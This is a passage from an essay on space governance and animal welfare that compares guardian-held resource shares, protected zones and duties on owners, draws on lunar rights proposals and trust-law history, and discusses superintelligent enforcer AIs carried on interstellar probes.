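Some campaigners want to give rights to the places themselves. The Australian Earth Laws Alliance's draft *Declaration of the Rights of the Moon* (2021) would entitle the Moon to "exist, persist and continue its vital cycles unaltered", keep its ecological integrity and stay free of war. According to Eos, the drafters were mainly Australian academics who wanted to start a conversation about exploiting the Moon for profit. Many people have signed it, but the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor notes that it is not legally binding.

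Alice Gorman, an archaeologist who studies space heritage, argued for the Moon's personhood in *Can the Moon be a person?*, published in The Conversation, pointing out that the Moon has been part of every hominin's culture for millions of years. *Managing the Moon* (Gorman and Gooch, 2021) suggests a body like the boards that speak for natural features in New Zealand. In a Kosmica Institute essay also called *Can the Moon be a person?*, Gorman adds that trustees might decide how much lunar ice people may use and set conditions on irreversible changes.

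Gorman's trustees are more practical than the declaration, which, read literally, would forbid even leaving a footprint. But they would need some idea of what is good for the Moon, and the declaration's answer doesn't fit, because it borrows the language of cycles and ecology from laws about living places, even calling the Moon an "intelligent" ecosystem. Kurki traced a river's interests to those of creatures such as eels and insects, but the Moon has no life. Its place in human culture is a good reason to protect parts of it as heritage, though for people's sake rather than the Moon's.

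The philosopher Holmes Rolston III offered a better basis in a 1986 essay on natural value in the solar system. He thought that natural processes give some places enough character and history to deserve respect, even if nothing lives there, but he didn't claim that planets have interests. He suggested sparing any place "spontaneously worthy of a proper name". This test would protect Olympus Mons, the giant volcano on Mars, but not every stretch of gravel, so it is much more usable than the declaration. However, people name what impresses them, so the test depends on human taste more than Rolston wanted.

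Trustees would also need legal authority. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, which bars national appropriation, might not prevent a trust from holding the Moon for the Moon's own sake, because the trust wouldn't be a nation. Article I is a bigger problem. It leaves the Moon free for all states to explore and use, so no trustee could veto a mine unless that rule changed.

A national court could bind its own country's companies. In the University of Waikato's *Outer Space Conference Book of Abstracts*, Diego Mauricio Álvarez Mejía applies the rights of nature in Ecuador's constitution to space activities, including mining and the crowding of orbits. The constitution also asserts Ecuador's rights over part of the orbit above the equator, where many communications satellites sit. But an Ecuadorian judge could not stop a Chinese or American satellite.

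### One thousand units, three ways

Suppose that governments divide the reachable universe into 1,000 units of 20 million galaxies each. There are 100 owners, and the governments are willing to devote the equivalent of 10 units to animals. They could do this in three ways.

They could give the animals a share of 10 units with a guardian to manage it, leaving each owner 9.9 units. They could instead declare the 10 units a protected zone that nobody may use. Or they could give the owners all 1,000 units and require each to spend 1 percent of its holding on looking after the animals there.

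| | Guardian's share | Protected zone | Duties on every owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each owner holds** | 9.9 units | 9.9 units | 10 units, with 0.1 spent on care |
| **The animals get** | 10 units to live on, rent out or trade for care | 10 untouched units, useful only to animals already there | Care wherever they live, but no property |
| **Who can take it away** | A careless or corrupt guardian, or whoever appoints one | Any owner nearby whom nobody stops | Each owner at home, or a majority that repeals the duty |
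| **Who would notice** | An auditor with access to the accounts | Neighbours with telescopes, once the light arrives | An inspector on the spot |

The protected zone would do almost nothing for animals, because hens and cows would live where people live, outside it. It suits Rolston's volcano much better. The Moon Agreement already allows for scientific preserves, and in 2004 the scientists Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck proposed a system of parks on Mars.

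People might raid a reserved zone once everything else is in use, but they would gain little. Martin Elvis and Tony Milligan, who want to leave seven-eighths of the solar system as wilderness, point out that an industry growing at 3.5 percent a year doubles in about 20 years. Once it had used one-eighth of the resources, it would exhaust the rest in about 60 more years. By the same arithmetic, a reserved zone holding 1 percent of the resources would supply that industry for less than four months.

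A share of resources that a guardian holds for animals can have the same expected value as a duty on owners to care for them, but the risks differ. Suppose the guardian has a 5 percent chance of turning corrupt and losing everything, while each of the 100 owners independently has a 5 percent chance of ignoring its duty. The expected loss is 5 percent of the total in both cases. The animals have a 95 percent chance of losing nothing under the guardian. If they depend on the owners' duties instead, there is a 99.4 percent chance that at least one owner neglects its animals, but practically no chance that all of them do.

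A share also doesn't protect animals outside it. A reader of *Stratified utopia*, an essay about giving different values their own parts of the universe, objects that some people's utopias make things worse by other people's standards. If one owner fills a galaxy with battery farms, the guardian's 10 units elsewhere don't help those hens. Some duties must therefore apply to every owner, whatever else the animals receive.

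For simple AI systems, the 10 units would have to be a fixed pool, so that owners couldn't enlarge it by copying programs.

### A place, a community and a court

The Whanganui's guardian looks after one river, and the iwi who live beside it have their own reasons to keep watch. If a council ignores the law, someone can go to court. A guardian for shares of resources in space would need a substitute for each of these conditions.

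A river's property is part of the river, but a herd of cows may live thousands of light-years from the galaxies held in its name. Its guardian would have to trade that distant matter for hay and veterinary care nearby, with owners who know that the guardian has few other customers. The simplest alternative is to locate the share where the animals are, with a small part in every settlement that keeps them.

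A new settlement has no community with a long attachment to the place. Settlers might form such an attachment, as people on Earth have done, but the guardian needs people to keep watch from the first day. Unlike the people who drink from the Atrato River, settlers have no personal stake in the guardian's work, so somebody would have to hire inspectors and protect them from the owners they inspect.

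The court is the hardest to replace. Ecuador's Constitutional Court gave a ministry six months to start a plan for Los Cedros. An order to a settlement at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, would take over four years to arrive, and one to the Andromeda galaxy would take about 2.5 million years. In August 2026, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposed that every probe leaving the solar system carry its own enforcer, a superintelligent AI stronger than anything the settlers could build, which would prevent them from seizing other people's property, destroying the universe or causing astronomical suffering.

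A machine like this could stop an owner from invading the wards' share. It could also enforce a contract under which a distant owner cares for animals in return for resources. Without the machine, neither side could easily check on the other, because from far away a computer running one kind of mind looks much like a computer running another.

But the nightwatchman is a poor substitute for an ordinary court. Forethought wants it to act only against harms on a galactic scale and to leave settlers alone otherwise, so it would ignore one starving herd. If lawmakers widened its job to cover that herd, it would have to monitor every barn. The same machine would also be both police and judge, and nobody nearby could overrule it. A fault common to all the copies could affect every settlement at once. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without very strong guarantees that the machines would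 enforce only the narrow code.

It also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another. A cruel owner could then mistreat their own animals, though they could not harm people in other galaxies.

### Losing 0.1 percent a year

A guardian could keep every rule and still lose nearly everything slowly. If a share loses a fraction f each year to fees, bad bargains or small encroachments, the part left after t years is (1 − f)ᵗ. At 0.1 percent a year, f is 0.001, and the animals' 10 units, or 200 million galaxies, shrink as follows:

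| Years | Part left | Galaxies left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 200 million |
| 1,000 | 37% | 74 million |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 9,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.0000002% | Less than half of one |

A fee of 0.1 percent is low for an investment fund on Earth, where returns usually cover it many times over. A galaxy doesn't grow, so a yearly fee would shrink the holding itself. The animals would lose their claim to almost every galaxy on the list long before a probe could reach Andromeda, the nearest large one.

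Charging the fee on the share's output would prevent most of this. If the guardian gives inspectors 0.1 percent of the energy from its stars each year, the stars stay in the share and the animals always keep 99.9 percent of the output. A ban on transfers, like the one that protects the Whanganui's bed, would prevent losses through bad sales. Neither rule would stop a neighbour from moving the boundary a little every century.

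The formula also applies to sudden loss. If a guardian has a 0.1 percent chance each year of losing the whole share, the share has a 37 percent chance of being intact after 1,000 years. Splitting it among ten independent guardians raises the chance that at least one part survives to 99 percent. After 10,000 years, the chance that any part survives is only about 0.05 percent even with ten guardians, so splitting only delays the likely loss of the whole share.

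By contrast, postponing the division for five million years would lose the animals only about as much as one year of the 0.1 percent fee, on Ord's estimate of how quickly resources move out of reach. Lawmakers who don't yet know how to prevent slow losses therefore have good reason to wait until they do.

### Trusts that outlast their founders

The law mostly discourages people from tying up property for the distant future. Since the Duke of Norfolk's Case in 1682, English judges have limited how long a private owner can control property after death. The traditional limit was the lifetime of someone already living plus 21 years, and Parliament has since set a limit of 125 years for most new trusts. Several American states have dropped their limits. A trust for a pet usually ends when the animal dies.

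These rules exist because people who are alive should be able to decide how to use what is around them. That argument is stronger for a share meant to last 10,000 years, about twice as long as writing has existed.

Charities are mostly exempt from time limits on trusts and can go on indefinitely. The Hospital of St Cross in Winchester, an almshouse founded in the 1130s, still houses elderly people. In the early nineteenth century its master, the Earl of Guilford, kept much of its income for himself, and a court ruled against him in 1853. The almshouse survived partly because people nearby could see how its residents lived and could complain.

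Medieval donors endowed chantries with land to pay priests to pray for the donors' souls. The beneficiaries were dead, so they could not object when Parliament abolished chantries in 1547 and the Crown took the chantries' property. If the people around a guardian's share for animals stopped believing that the animals mattered, the share would resemble a chantry more than an almshouse.

Purposes also go out of date. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young married craftsmen for 200 years. Apprenticeships declined and few such borrowers remained, so the managers found other uses for the money. By 1990 Boston's fund held about $4.5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million, although both had started with the same sum and instructions.

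On Earth a judge can give an outdated charity a new purpose. Distant settlements would need their own judges, whose decisions would soon diverge. Forethought would let the nightwatchmen receive new rules by message from a legitimate authority, but the expansion of the universe would eventually carry some settlements beyond the reach of messages. The founders would have to write the power to change the purpose into the original instructions, and whoever held that power could also use it to take the share away.

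### What a herd needs

The strongest case against giving animals galaxies is that they would have no use for them. Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, yet it supports all the life on its surface. A hen needs food, space and protection from cruelty, and a simple AI system needs at most some electricity and a rule against careless deletion. *AI welfare vs. AI rights* similarly argues that economic rights mostly help the most capable digital minds, while weaker ones need others to protect their welfare.

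In 2020 Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn suggested that a good future would satisfy many different values wherever this takes only a tiny fraction of all resources. Decent care for animals is one example. On this view, owners would be so rich that they would hardly notice what they gave up, and a guardian with property of its own would be unnecessary.

Farming gives some reason to doubt this. Keeping hens out of cages adds only a little to the price of an egg, and rich countries could easily afford it, yet most of the world's laying hens still live in cages. Protection that costs little can still fail when the people who must pay for it don't want to. A guardian with its own income can at least hire inspectors and buy feed without asking them. Australia's environmental water holder kept its water when politicians turned against further purchases.

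Some people want much more than this because they think a universe with more happy animals or digital minds would be better. They argue for whole galaxies on behalf of beings that don't exist yet, but a guardian's duty is to its existing ward. Everyone else should decide whether to create trillions more wards, and a guardian whose budget grew with the number of wards would be a poor adviser on that decision.

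For the animals that do exist, a small income nearby would do more than a large holding far away. If owners had to reserve one-billionth of the output of every Sun-like star they settled, the guardian at each star would have enough energy for about two Earths' worth of life. Across all 1,000 units, the reserved shares would add up to a millionth of a unit. An owner who controlled the whole star could still cut off the supply, so even with this small claim, a guardian would need someone nearby who could force the owner to restore it.
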